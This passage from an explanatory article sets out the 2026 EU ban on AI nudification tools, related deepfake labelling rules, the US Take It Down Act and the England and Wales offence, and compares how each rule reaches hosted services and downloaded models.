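### What the new laws can reach

The EU responded by banning "nudification" systems. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban directly to the outrage over Grok. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through parliament, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the apps' victims were "overwhelmingly women".

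The EU banned nudification tools through Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* reports that the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers sexual or intimate images of people made without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material.

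The ban covers more than apps that advertise undressing. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that nobody may put a system on the EU market for this purpose, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The second condition matters for general tools such as Grok, whose owner could otherwise argue that the tool wasn't made to undress people. The ban also covers deployers, the people who use a system to make such material. But the AI Act's usual definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who does this at home will probably have to be prosecuted under national criminal law.

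The ban applies to open models too, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited uses. But someone who publishes a model's weights is in a harder position than a website owner, because it is not yet clear what measures would be "reasonable" for a model that anyone can alter.

The EU has required labels on deepfakes and software-readable marks on AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including generated ones, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. In England and Wales, creating such an image of an adult became a crime in early 2026, even if the maker never shares it.

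| Rule | If a hosted service made the picture | If a downloaded model made it |
|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Authorities can make the owner add safeguards or leave the EU market | They can act against whoever publishes or sells the model, but can't recall existing copies |
| EU labelling rules | The owner can mark every picture | A user can often switch the marking off |
| Copyright ruling against a developer | The owner can filter, retrain or withdraw the model | The developer can stop distributing it, but old copies still work |
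| US removal rule | The website showing the picture must remove it | The same |
| Crime of making the picture | Account records may identify the user | Police usually need the picture or the computer |

The removal rule is the only one that works equally well for hosted tools and for models people install themselves, because it applies however the picture was made. But it takes effect later than the other rules, after someone has published the picture and the person in it has found out. A ban on hosted tools can prevent the picture from being made. It affects people who would use a free website to make a fake nude of a classmate but would not install a model to do it.
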